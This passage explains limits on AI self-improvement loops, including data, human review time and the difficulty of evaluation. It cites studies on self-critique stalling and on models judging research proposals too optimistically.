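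Data could limit the loop too. If most progress comes from better training data, as one researcher argues, an AI that only tunes code will soon run out of gains, though the AI might also learn to make better data. Human direction also limits speed. If people spend 20% of a project's time choosing problems and reviewing results, doing everything else instantly makes the project only five times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

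Some of these limits come partly from evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance first on work that takes few resources to check, such as making code run faster, and note that designing new architectures takes more. A loop could therefore accelerate on the first kind of task without becoming much better at others. Outside checks can also restart a loop that has stalled. In another study in the survey, models criticised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount that changed fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round got the answers changing again.

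Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two tasks, first deciding which questions to consider and then evaluating the proposed directions. Current models are poor at evaluation. In a test on 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about whether the methods were sound. A better evaluator wouldn't solve the problem of deciding which questions to consider, because a loop can have an accurate score and still be working on a question that is no longer worth answering.
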